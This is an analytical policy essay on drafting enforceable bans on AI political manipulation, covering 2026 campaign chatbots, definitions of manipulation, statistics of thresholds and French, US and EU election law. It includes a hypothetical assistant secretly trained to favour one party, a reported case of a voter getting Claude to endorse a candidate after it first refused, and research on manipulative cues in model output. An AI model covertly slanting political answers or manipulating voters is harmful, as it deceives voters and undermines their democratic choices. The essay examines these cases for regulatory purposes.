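# Making a ban on large-scale AI political manipulation measurable and enforceable

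## The rule and what its author has to decide

A ban on large-scale AI political manipulation is a law or election regulation that forbids people from using AI to steer large numbers of voters by unfair means. Brazil included one in its rules for the 2026 elections, and the European Union has a broader ban on manipulative AI. The systems at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can write messages and hold conversations. Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or actions through communication, and it is the purpose of election campaigns. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, though scholars and legislators define it differently.

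An inspector cannot see whether AI has bypassed a voter's reasoning. Whoever drafts the ban therefore has to base it on something observable, and decide whom to hold responsible for it and what error rate to accept.

### Campaign chatbots and voting advice in 2026

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were probably the first with significant use of LLMs, both by campaigns to talk to voters and by voters to ask about campaigns.

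Texting chatbots are a new campaign tool. A campaign, or a firm it hires, gives an LLM approved material and instructions on how to engage people. A human usually writes and sends the first text, and the model takes over once somebody replies, as the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explained in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Ace Parsi, a Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", used one in his challenge to a Republican congressman in West Virginia.

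Before an April election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, Defend Our Courts, an outside group that backed the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, worked with a company called Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The texts introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and invited questions. By the group's own count, reported in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 replied, a rate of about 0.9%. Taylor won by a wide margin, so the result cannot show whether the chatbot changed any votes.

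Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about one per 100 texts. The firm also says 5% to 10% of people respond. Both figures can be right only if it texts each person several times or doesn't count short replies as conversations. These figures come from the vendors, and nobody has a count for the whole industry. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025. It was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by the summer.

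Many more voters ask general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude about the election than text back to a campaign. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) put them at 8% of US adults in October, or roughly 20 million people. That share is still small, though Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information of some kind. A May poll in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% of registered voters were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, but only 9% of those undecided about Congress, whom a manipulator would most want to reach.

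*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on two collections of real chatbot queries. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and users asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for a judgement on whom to support.

Some voters do ask chatbots whom to vote for, and they tend to get an answer on the second try. Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles Democrat, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude refused at first. After she asked for progressive groups' guides and for strategic options, it told her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes her case and that of an Atlanta libertarian who got ChatGPT to name a candidate in much the same way. These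 cases seem to conflict with a study by the AI-marketing platform Evertune, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, which found that chatbots will not endorse a candidate. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that finding and an estimate of 650,000 political prompts a week. The estimate is hard to reconcile with 20 million users unless most of them asked very little.

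KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* recounts that AI-made advertisements also spread in 2026, including a fake video of the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico. An advertisement usually leaves a copy that anyone can examine, but chats are private and each one is different.

### Four things an inspector could look for

Suppose the rule were only that no one may use AI to manipulate voters at scale. An inspector could not use it to judge the Wisconsin texts, because it sets no number for "scale" and doesn't specify which features make a conversation manipulative.

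Reading the transcripts would not settle the matter either, because two honest inspectors could disagree about the same conversation. Claude's answer to Mia Taylor favoured one candidate over another, but she had asked for strategic advice and supplied her own politics. Rafael Batista, who studies the behavioural effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, worries that such answers strengthen whatever leaning the voter already had. "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world," he said in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Robert Siebelink, a Californian who filled out a ballot with Claude's help in under half an hour, called it the most informed voting he had ever done.

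The drafter needs an observable, and there are four candidates.

- Conduct, meaning who speaks and under what identity. The inspector has to see the message, trace its sender and establish whether a person or a machine wrote it. North Dakota and California already regulate conduct: campaigns there must tell recipients in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant.
- Technique, meaning how the system tries to persuade, for instance by inventing a fact or a false deadline. The inspector has to read the conversations, or a fair sample of them, against a list of forbidden methods.
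- Scale, meaning how many people the operation reaches. The inspector needs the sending records and a fixed unit of counting. In Wisconsin the answer is 1.1 million if the unit is a recipient and about 10,000 if it is a conversation.
- Effect, meaning how far opinions or votes moved. The inspector has to know what the same voters would have thought without the messages, so somebody must have left a comparable group of voters alone.

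Conduct and scale are the easiest to check because they leave ordinary business records, but they are also the furthest from the harm. A chatbot that identifies itself as a chatbot and texts accurate voting records to a million people may harm nobody, while one that lies to 500 people in a close council race may decide the result. Effect is the closest to what legislators fear, but no record shows it.

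### Whom the rule can bind

The developer is the company or group that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It knows how it trained the model, and it can search the conversations on its own service. In June 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had disrupted a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts aimed at US opinion on tariffs, AI policy and data centres, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*. Outsiders lack this access. Batista told NPR that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models select sources. An inspector who types in a voter's question may not get the answer the voter got, because answers can differ from one user to the next, as Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. If a developer has published its model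 for download, it may not see how others use the model on their own machines.

The deployer is the campaign, firm, state or person that uses the model to reach voters. It holds the instructions, the approved material, the list of recipients and usually the transcripts, which is nearly everything an inspector would need to assess technique or scale. It also has reasons to keep quiet. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that clients avoid publicity, partly to protect their methods and partly because they cannot tell how the public will react. A deployer also does not fully know what its system will produce. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns of chatbots making promises that the campaign may not endorse. A rule that requires intent would be hard to apply to such promises.

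Someone other than the candidate often deploys the AI. Taylor's campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it could not control outside groups. The US Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 that its existing prohibition on misrepresentation covers AI, but its authority there extends only to candidates and their agents, not to political action committees, foreign states or private firms, according to The Regulatory Review. A state rule with the same limits would not have covered the Wisconsin operation.

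Platforms such as social networks, phone companies and bulk-texting services carry the messages. A platform can see which accounts send messages, how many they send and when. It often knows who pays, and it can compare thousands of senders. It generally cannot tell which model wrote a message or what instructions the model had.

When a voter asks ChatGPT for advice, there is no separate deployer, so the developer is the obvious party for the rule to bind. But campaigns influence those answers too. The Evertune study found that chatbots repeatedly returned to the issue pages of Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, because the pages were detailed and clearly labelled. NOTUS reports that the study urged other campaigns to learn from this. If an answer then leans towards Ossoff, the developer did not intend it, and the campaign only published a good website.

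A rule's author also has to define "AI". Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the company's assistant differs from generative chatbots like ChatGPT because it draws only on the client's data. NPR described the same company's product as part of the trend towards generative AI texting. If a ban covered only "generative AI", a defendant could argue that it does not apply to their product.

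### What an experiment can establish

None of these parties can tell from its records alone what effect a message had. Ballots are secret, and people who reply to a political text differ from people who ignore it. They may care more or have half decided already, so comparing the two groups would confuse the chatbot's influence with those differences.

A randomised experiment removes the problem by choosing at random who gets the message. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 voters are randomly assigned to talk with a chatbot that argues for a candidate, while the other 1,000 talk with one about a neutral subject. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party, interest and everything else. If 44% of the first group and 40% of the second support the candidate afterwards, the treatment effect, which is the average difference in outcome between the groups, is 4 percentage points. Percentage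 points measure the difference between two percentages, so going from 40% to 44% is a rise of 4 points but a 10% increase in the number of supporters. Confusing the two would put a rule's limit in the wrong place.

Another random split of the same voters would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one such draw to the next. For two groups of 1,000 with support of 44% and 40% it is

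√(0.44 × 0.56 / 1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. By convention researchers report a range of about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which here runs from roughly −0.3 to 8.3 points. So the experiment is compatible with a large effect and also with none. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people: with 4,000 in each group it falls to 1.1 points and the range narrows to about 1.8 to 6.2. Polls have standard errors as well. The 8% figure for chatbot use comes from 5,273 adults, a sample size given in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), and its standard error is about 0.4 points before any allowance for how the pollster weighted the answers.

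### Two ways for a threshold to fail

A threshold is an observable value or condition that separates permitted from prohibited conduct. Suppose the rule prohibits any chatbot that moves support by more than 3 points, and the inspector runs the larger experiment, which has a standard error of 1.1. A chatbot whose true effect is 2 points is lawful, but the experiment will put its effect above 3 about 18% of the time. This is a false positive, where the test marks lawful conduct as a breach. A chatbot whose true effect is 4 points will measure below 3 equally often, which is a miss. Raising the limit produces fewer false positives but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse, so reducing both requires better measurement.

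A further difficulty is that when breaches are rare, even a decent test will accuse mostly innocent campaigns. If 20 of 1,000 campaigns manipulate voters, a test that catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent will flag 18 manipulators and 49 lawful campaigns, so nearly three-quarters of the accused are innocent. This gives people who think the danger is exaggerated a second argument, provided they are right that manipulation is rare.

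False positives do more harm in politics than in most regulated trades. A campaign silenced for the last fortnight before a vote cannot recover that time by winning an appeal, whereas a food company can resume selling food. The officials who enforce the rule may owe their posts to one of the contestants, which gives them a motive to find breaches on the other side. In the United States, domestic political speech has the strongest constitutional protection. A loose criterion such as "used AI to influence voters" would also cover a large part of ordinary campaigning. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 59% of the consultants in an industry survey use AI in their work at least weekly.

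Voters also lose a source of information if developers respond to a vague ban by refusing all political questions. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer that chatbots have to be weighed against the alternative, since few people will spend hours researching a ballot at the county clerk's office. The tools do make mistakes. Bode and Groome cite an audit in which most chatbot answers about voting times, places and eligibility were right about 92% to 95% of the time, with worse results in Spanish. But a ban on manipulation will not correct these mistakes, because an unintentional error about a polling place is not manipulation.

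Failing to catch manipulation can be just as final, because an election it has swung is very hard to rerun. That is a reason to inspect early and often, but not to punish on thin evidence. An inspector can reasonably demand a campaign's sending records on a suspicion far too weak to justify ordering the campaign to stop sending messages.

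## Defining the prohibited conduct

The usual short definition of manipulation, persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, is too loose for a statute. Taken literally, "bypass" covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), popular accounts wildly exaggerate how well those methods work. In *Regulating AI*, Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023) found no concrete evidence that anyone had used AI for them. A literal rule would therefore forbid almost nothing that campaigns do.

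If "bypassing" reasoning means influencing people by anything other than reasons, the rule covers a graphic warning about texting while driving, and arguably a candidate's decision to wear a good suit. The drafter could count emotions as part of reasoning, but then someone would still have to decide which emotional appeals are fair, which is what the definition was meant to establish.

Philosophers have proposed sharper accounts. Six cases help to show what each would do in an inspector's hands.

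### Six test cases

- **A.** A campaign chatbot introduces itself as an AI working for the candidate and argues accurately.
- **B.** The same chatbot, just as open about what it is, tells voters that the opponent voted to close a hospital. She did not.
- **C.** One operator runs 5,000 AI accounts that pose as ordinary citizens. Everything they post about the candidates is true.
- **D.** A comedian publishes a deepfake, an AI-made video of a real person, in which a senator auctions his vote on a shopping channel.
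- **E.** A popular general-purpose assistant secretly favours one party. Its developer trained it to give that party's arguments more room and warmer wording, though never to state a falsehood, and told nobody.
- **F.** A volunteer drafts 200 messages with an LLM and posts them all under her own name.

Most people would presumably permit A, D and F and ban C and E. B is more divisive than it looks, because banning it would require officials to decide what is true in politics.

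### Five accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, an influence is hidden if its target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. To apply this definition, an inspector would have to establish what a voter knew about the speaker and the method, and what she could have found out. The inspector could check whether the message named its sponsor, but would have no evidence of whether she noticed that the campaign had put crime figures first because that order did best in its tests. Such ordering is lawful and routine, yet this definition would cover it, since people seldom notice how framing affects them.

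The account doesn't cover pressure applied openly. Suppose a chatbot texts a widower every evening that he will be letting his late wife down if he doesn't vote for her party. The messages may influence his vote even though he can see exactly what the chatbot is doing.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds that Susser et al. count an influence as manipulation only if it is successfully hidden. Under that definition, a voter who sees through the trick has not been manipulated, so a campaign's guilt would depend on how alert its audience was. A drafter can avoid this problem by prohibiting the attempt to hide the influence. Klenk notes that Susser et al. reject that change, but a legislature need not follow them.

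In *Manipulation in Politics*, Robert Noggle (2021) restates a definition of manipulation as "the attempt to get someone to adopt any faulty mental state". A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it does not fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on what matters less.

An inspector applying this standard would need to know how much fear is appropriate. Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" advertisement showed a small child counting petals just before a nuclear explosion, and insinuated that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. It was lawful, and people often cite it as a model of manipulation. But a voter who thought Goldwater reckless would have considered the fear proportionate, so an inspector would have had to rule on the main issue of the election to rule on the advertisement. Noggle himself points out that Churchill's wartime speeches also stirred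 emotions, yet it seems wrong to call them manipulative.

Some philosophers avoid this by asking what the influencer believed, in this case whether the campaign itself thought the fear was excessive. Noggle points out that this is difficult in politics, because dozens of people may work on one advertisement and it is unclear whose opinion of it should count. If an LLM writes each reply during the conversation, perhaps no human had an opinion of that message.

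The account also does not clearly cover nagging. A chatbot that texts a man forty times until he pledges his support has not obviously given him a false belief or a misplaced emotion. In a 2025 version of the theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle also counts giving in against one's better judgement as a mistake that a manipulator can induce. That would cover the forty texts, but the inspector would have to prove what the man's better judgement was.

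*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The standard is objective, so an inspector can apply it to the message without interviewing the voter. She has to judge how much thought the message encourages and whether that is enough. This has no unit of measurement, and Sunstein deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open because he thinks manipulation comes in degrees.

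One of Sunstein's examples of manipulation is a campaign advertisement with unflattering photographs of the opponent, frightening music and accurate quotations taken out of context. Campaigns lawfully broadcast such advertisements all the time. Sunstein finds manipulation in every political campaign and concludes that regulating it in general would do far more harm than good.

His test could miss a foreign government that secretly runs a policy adviser, if the adviser sets out long arguments and welcomes objections. One might reply that nobody can reflect properly without knowing who is speaking. The word "sufficiently" is vague enough to fit either that reply or its opposite, which is a good reason to keep it out of the rule.

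Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. An influencer manipulates a person by using some method to get them to do, think or feel something while disregarding whether the method reveals to them any reasons there may be for doing so. In practice, the test is whether the campaign would have used the same method even if that method had shown voters no reason at all.

Although this account concerns state of mind, it may have the best documentary evidence of the five. A deployer usually has its instructions to the model, logs of which scripts it tested, and the metric it asked the vendor to raise. If the vendor kept whichever script won the most pledges and nobody checked what the script said, those records document the carelessness.

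Klenk's account also covers how a campaign picks the subject line of a fundraising email. He accepts that it makes much ordinary selling manipulative, and replies that manipulation is not necessarily wrong. A philosopher can give that reply, but a ban has to identify wrongful conduct. The account also misses a zealot who sets up the fake citizens of case C because he believes their posts give people good reasons.

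Klenk also doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most AI systems of the time could not even grasp causes. If that were right, every political chatbot, including A, would be manipulative. A drafter can avoid the question by asking only about the deployer's choices.

The last approach lists manipulative techniques. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) build on a 2024 taxonomy by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues. They treat manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and they look for specific manipulative cues in what a model writes. An inspector could do the same with a campaign's transcripts without knowing anything about the voter.

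The ban's scope then depends on what is on the list. Zhong and colleagues drew up a list to help people apply the EU's rules. It includes exploiting the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the examples that come most easily to mind. But a candidate who opens a speech on policing with last month's local murder does that lawfully. The list would probably miss case E, because each of the assistant's answers might look fair by itself, with the slant visible only across thousands of them.

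### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning, and by their definition manipulation always causes it, even if nobody changes their mind. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person.

A rule has to say whether it targets process harm or outcome harm, because either can occur without the other. If the chatbot in case B tells its story about the hospital to 10,000 people and they all ignore it, it causes process harm but no outcome harm. The accurate chatbot in case A could win over a tenth of the voters it talks to, which would be a large effect, without causing any process harm. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive" efficacy, not manipulative, because people may change their minds after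 a conversation in response to fair arguments as well as unfair ones. A rule based only on how far opinion moved would therefore penalize the most persuasive arguments most heavily, even if they were fair.

Proving outcome harm to a voter also requires showing that she voted against her own interest, which no official in a democracy should decide. The drafter could instead define the harm as harm to the electorate, since Akbulut and colleagues suggest that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. But the inspector would then have to estimate the effect on the whole vote.

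An inspector cannot measure the effect of manipulation by counting manipulative techniques. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successfully it influenced people.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. For election campaigns, a process rule, which bans methods regardless of their effect, seems the better choice because an inspector can apply it before polling day and without judging anyone's vote. It also fits the moral objection better because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. The drawback is that a process rule will sometimes punish an operation that achieved nothing, though evidence of effect could still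 bear on the size of the penalty.

### Substitutes that an inspector can observe

Defining manipulation may be a mistake. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that it has no clear boundary, only features that are present to a greater or lesser degree. Anne Barnhill, also a philosopher, thinks it is often more useful to name the particular feature people object to and ask whether that is a problem. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, favours a moral right against manipulation but sees a serious risk that a legal right would be vague and overbroad. He suggests that legislators start by prohibiting the most egregious practices. His examples are commercial, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money. In elections, five practices are obvious ones to prohibit first.

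Under a ban on false statements of fact, an inspector can check a claim against a record, such as a roll call vote on a hospital. The ban would not cover attack advertisements that quote accurately. It would also not cover the "Daisy" advertisement, because its insinuation about Goldwater was a prediction, which no record could confirm or refute.

False identity means posing as somebody who does not exist, such as an invented nurse in Ohio. Account registrations and payment details can expose it. A rule against it would not cover people who lie under their own names, and a loosely drafted one would cover every citizen who posts under a pseudonym. Impersonation means using a real person's name, face or voice without permission. It is probably the easiest of the five to prove, since that person can testify, but a rule against it would not cover invented people and would cover satire unless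 it included an exemption.

An inspector checks for undisclosed sponsorship by tracing payments. A ban on undisclosed sponsorship therefore misses anyone who acts unpaid or spends their own money, and it sets no limit on how misleading a message can be once it names its sponsor.

Automated fake accounts are detectable, if at all, through signs of common control, such as shared payments or posting patterns. A rule limited to such accounts would exempt an office of paid staff doing the same work by hand, as well as a single, openly automated account that posts lies.

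Four of these substitutes break hidden influence down into facts that someone can check: who is speaking, who is paying, whose face is shown, and how many people are involved. The rule on false statements covers a narrow form of the faulty belief Noggle describes. The philosophy of manipulation therefore still helps the drafter choose which facts to ask for, even if the operative clause never uses the word "manipulation".

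### Where the definitions disagree

The table shows whether each case would be a breach under each definition. Several entries are judgement calls that opposing lawyers would contest.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Too little reflection | Carelessness | Technique list | Observable substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accurate, disclosed chatbot | No | No | No | If the campaign cared only about votes | No | No |
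| B. Same chatbot, false claims | Yes | If deliberate | Probably | If nobody cared whether they were true | Yes | Yes: false statement |
| C. 5,000 fake citizens, true posts | Yes | Yes: false belief about how many agree | Unclear | Depends on the operator's motive | Only if the list covers identity | Yes: false identity, fake accounts |
| D. Satirical deepfake | Only if viewers take it as real | Probably not | Probably | Depends on the comedian's aim | Possibly | Yes: impersonation, unless exempt |
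| E. Secretly partisan assistant | Yes | If deliberate | Unclear | If the developer cared only about votes | Probably not | No |
| F. Volunteer with 200 messages | No | Depends on content | Depends on content | Depends on her motive | Depends on content | No, if her facts are right |

Case B shows why intent matters. LLMs sometimes make things up, so the campaign may never have meant to mention a hospital. Noggle's definition requires an attempt, and Sunstein also says manipulation requires an intentional manipulator. Klenk's definition would cover a campaign that deployed the chatbot and never checked what it told people. A simple rule against false statements could leave out intent, but it would then punish honest mistakes.

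In case C, nothing is wrong with any individual post, so an inspector who checks them one at a time, against a list of techniques or for signs of reflection, could pass them all. The deception is in how many people seem to be posting, and the inspector needs to know who controls the accounts to detect it.

Under the hidden-influence definition, whether the video in Case D is a breach depends on its audience. On the comedian's own channel, nobody thinks the senator is really selling his vote. If a stranger reposts the clip without the context, some viewers will believe it, and the video becomes a breach. A sensible rule would hold the person who removed the context responsible. The impersonation rule prohibits even the comedian's original post unless the drafter adds an exception for satire, which requires defining satire.

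Under a ban on hidden influence, the volunteer in case F is safe only if she does not have to disclose her use of an LLM. If undisclosed AI drafting counts as hidden influence, she has broken the rule 200 times, and so has anyone who let a chatbot tidy up a post about the election without disclosing it.

Defining the conduct as hidden influence comes closest to the verdicts most people would want, and the substitutes let an inspector check most of it. They fail on E, which may have a larger audience than all the other cases combined, because the assistant uses no false name and makes no false statement. If the developer acts on its own initiative, there is also no sponsor to disclose. If the developer advertised the assistant as neutral, the inspector could treat that as a false statement of fact. Otherwise the rule needs a separate duty for developers, such as disclosing any political slant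 they train in, and the inspector needs a way to find a slant that no single answer reveals.

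## Numerical thresholds already used in election law

Long before chatbots, legislators dealt with disguised campaign advertising, viral lies and automated phone calls by writing rules based on facts that an official can count or check, such as dates, amounts of money, audience size or the kind of voice used in a call.

### Television advertisements in the United States

In 1976 the US Supreme Court held that spending rules for independent groups could apply only to advertisements that expressly asked people to elect or defeat a candidate. Groups soon learned which words to avoid. An advertisement could attack a senator for thirty seconds, end by asking viewers to phone her office, and pass as a discussion of policy.

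In 2002 Congress added a category called the "electioneering communication", which covers advertisements regardless of what they ask people to do. Under the current regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Electioneering communication*, an advertisement qualifies if it clearly identifies a candidate for federal office and runs on broadcast, cable or satellite television or radio within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary. If the candidate is running for Congress, at least 50,000 people in the district or state must also be able to receive it. For the midterms of 3 November 2026, the 60-day window opened on 4 September.

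Anyone who spends more than $10,000 on these advertisements in a calendar year must file a form with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*, and each advertisement must say who paid for it. The law firm Wiley adds in *Federal Electioneering Communication Rules Apply Starting September 6* that the form is due within 24 hours and lists donors who gave for the purpose of the advertising. A donor who gives to a group's general funds without mentioning advertisements can therefore stay off the form.

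The 50,000 threshold is based on how many people in the district could receive the broadcast, whether or not they watch it. For a television station, the figure is the population of the part of the district inside its signal area. For a channel available only on cable or satellite, it is the number of subscribers multiplied by the average size of a US household. At 2.5 people per household, a cable system reaches the threshold with 20,000 subscribers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone companies, agreed to publish the figures in a database, and FEC (2002) recorded that both agencies expected this to be difficult. If the FCC's website shows that an audience is too small, the advertiser has a complete defence. If the website has no figure, reasonably relying on a letter from the station is enough. An advertiser can therefore find out before the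 broadcast whether the rule applies, which a campaign could not do under a ban on "manipulation".

The 50,000-person threshold has little to do with persuasion. That many people make up about 6.6% of an average House district but only 0.13% of California. The threshold seems to serve mainly to exclude stations whose signal barely reaches the relevant voters. The 60-day window rests on a better argument, that advertisements naming a candidate so close to a vote are usually about the vote. There are exceptions, however. Wiley points out that the rule covers a radio advertisement that mentions a congressman only because his name is part of a bill's title, or one that thanks the vice president for supporting a bill. When opponents of the law sued, the two sides disputed how many advertisements inside the window had no electoral purpose. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2003 without settling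 that number.

At first the definition also triggered a ban on corporations and unions paying for such advertisements from their general funds. The Court narrowed that ban in 2007 and struck it down in 2010, but upheld the disclosure requirement. A crude numerical threshold is much easier to defend when crossing it triggers a duty to disclose than when it triggers a ban on speech.

Advertisers can avoid the rule by running the same advertisement a day before the window opens, or by attacking a policy without identifying the candidate. They can also use exemptions, although the FEC has removed the one for charities (FEC, 2005). The largest remaining exemption covers print, the internet, email and telephone calls. The rule would not have applied to the Wisconsin chatbot even if it had texted voters about a federal race.

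### False information in France

France's law against the manipulation of information, *LOI n° 2018-1202 du 22 décembre 2018* (2018), lets a judge order the removal of an inaccurate or misleading statement of fact that could distort the coming vote. Its spread online must be deliberate, massive, and either artificial or automated. A prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone else with an interest in the matter can apply, and the judge has 48 hours to decide. The order goes to the company that hosts the material or, failing that, to an internet access provider.

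The procedure is available from three months before the first day of the election month until the deciding round. According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, an earlier draft began the period with the decree that calls voters to the polls, but the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on legislation, thought this would not strictly limit the period. Deputies therefore borrowed the wording of an existing ban on paid advertising for candidates and capped the period at three months.

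The 48-hour deadline was also a compromise between speed and care, and two amendments to change it failed. Obono, Autain and colleagues (2018), in *Amendement n° CL44*, asked for 72 hours so that the judge could decide in calmer conditions. Masson, in *Amendement n° 3*, asked for 24 hours during the last fortnight because a candidate also needs time to spread the correction.

The law sets no number for "massive" and doesn't require anyone to report how widely a statement has spread, so the applicant has to find out. The law firm Seban & Associés (2025) reads the procedure as covering a deepfake amplified by bots, but not a single post or a home-made rumour, however malicious. The original bill's statement of reasons, published by the Assemblée nationale, also treats paid promotion as a technique for spreading false information widely. Anyone who can persuade real people to pass on a lie,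 without using payment or bots, therefore has a good chance of escaping the procedure.

Before the law took effect, the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, narrowed it further. According to the government's account of the decision in the Sénat's *Étude d’impact* (2026), the court excluded opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations. The law therefore covers only statements that can be objectively shown to be false, and their spread must meet all three of the law's conditions. Both the falsity and the danger to the vote must be manifest, and the judge must choose the remedy that restricts speech least.

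The only application so far came in May 2019, shortly before the European elections. Two elected politicians asked a Paris court to have Twitter remove a post by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, who had written that people had attacked the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital. Demonstrators had entered the hospital's grounds. According to Seban & Associés' *Fake News* (2019), the judge went through every criterion as the constitutional court had interpreted it. The post was exaggerated but had some link to real events, and its spread was neither artificial nor automated. It did not threaten the vote, because others had contested it at once and voters could make up their own minds. The court declared the request inadmissible.

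This case was a poor test of the law, because a minister's post under his own name is nothing like a bot network. There may have been no other case because the law deters people or because nothing serious enough happened, but the number of conditions probably matters too. An applicant has to prove manifest falsity, a manifest risk to the vote, intention, massive spread, and artificial or automated means. If she could prove each of these in 70% of genuine cases, and the chances were independent, she would prove all five in only 17% (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure would be higher, but each added condition still means fewer false positives and more missed cases. The platform also holds much of the evidence on automation, and 48 hours is a short time to obtain it.

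The limited period in which the procedure is available also causes problems. *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par «une centaine d'opérations» numériques d'ingérences étrangères* (David, 2026) reports that in October 2026, six months before the next presidential election, the interior minister Laurent Nuñez said about a hundred foreign digital operations had targeted the election since the summer. For a vote in April 2027, the procedure only becomes available on 1 January, so none of those operations could have come before the judge when Nuñez spoke.

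The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026), a government bill of July 2026, would extend the election procedure to local votes and create a similar one outside election periods for serious and imminent threats to the nation's fundamental interests. It would also let a decree set the judge's deadline. Senators were still examining the bill in late October and, David reports, thought it did not go far enough. The bill still puts no number on "massive" and still requires the spread to be deliberate and artificial or automated, so it would cover more of the year without making a case much easier to prove.

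### Political advertising in the European Union

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 sets no minimum audience or spend. It defines political advertising as a message that somebody prepares, places, promotes or spreads by any means, normally for payment, through in-house activity or as part of an advertising campaign. The message must also come from or on behalf of a political actor, or be "liable and designed" to influence a vote or legislation. The definition excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity and a politician's purely private or commercial messages.

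Each political advertisement needs a label and a notice. The sponsor supplies the information and the publisher makes it available. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026), notices include who controls or pays the sponsor, how much the advertisement and the wider campaign cost, and whether the money is public or private and from inside or outside the EU. The rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025. A public repository for the notices opened a year later as a pilot, and participation is voluntary.

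The regulation also limits targeting. Online advertisers may use personal data to choose who sees a political message only if the data came from the person concerned and that person gave explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or political opinions, or target anyone they know to be more than a year below voting age. In the three months before a vote, firms may not sell advertising services for that vote to most sponsors from outside the EU.

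Google and Meta responded by leaving the market. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) blames "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty, and the company stopped delivering such advertisements on 6 October 2025. Dachwitz's commentary *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026) argues that the companies made a calculated choice to ban political advertising instead of following the rules. Who Targets Me, a group that monitors online political advertising, puts part of the blame on the legislators in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026). It thinks the platforms would probably have stayed if the regulation had covered only transparency and advertiser verification.

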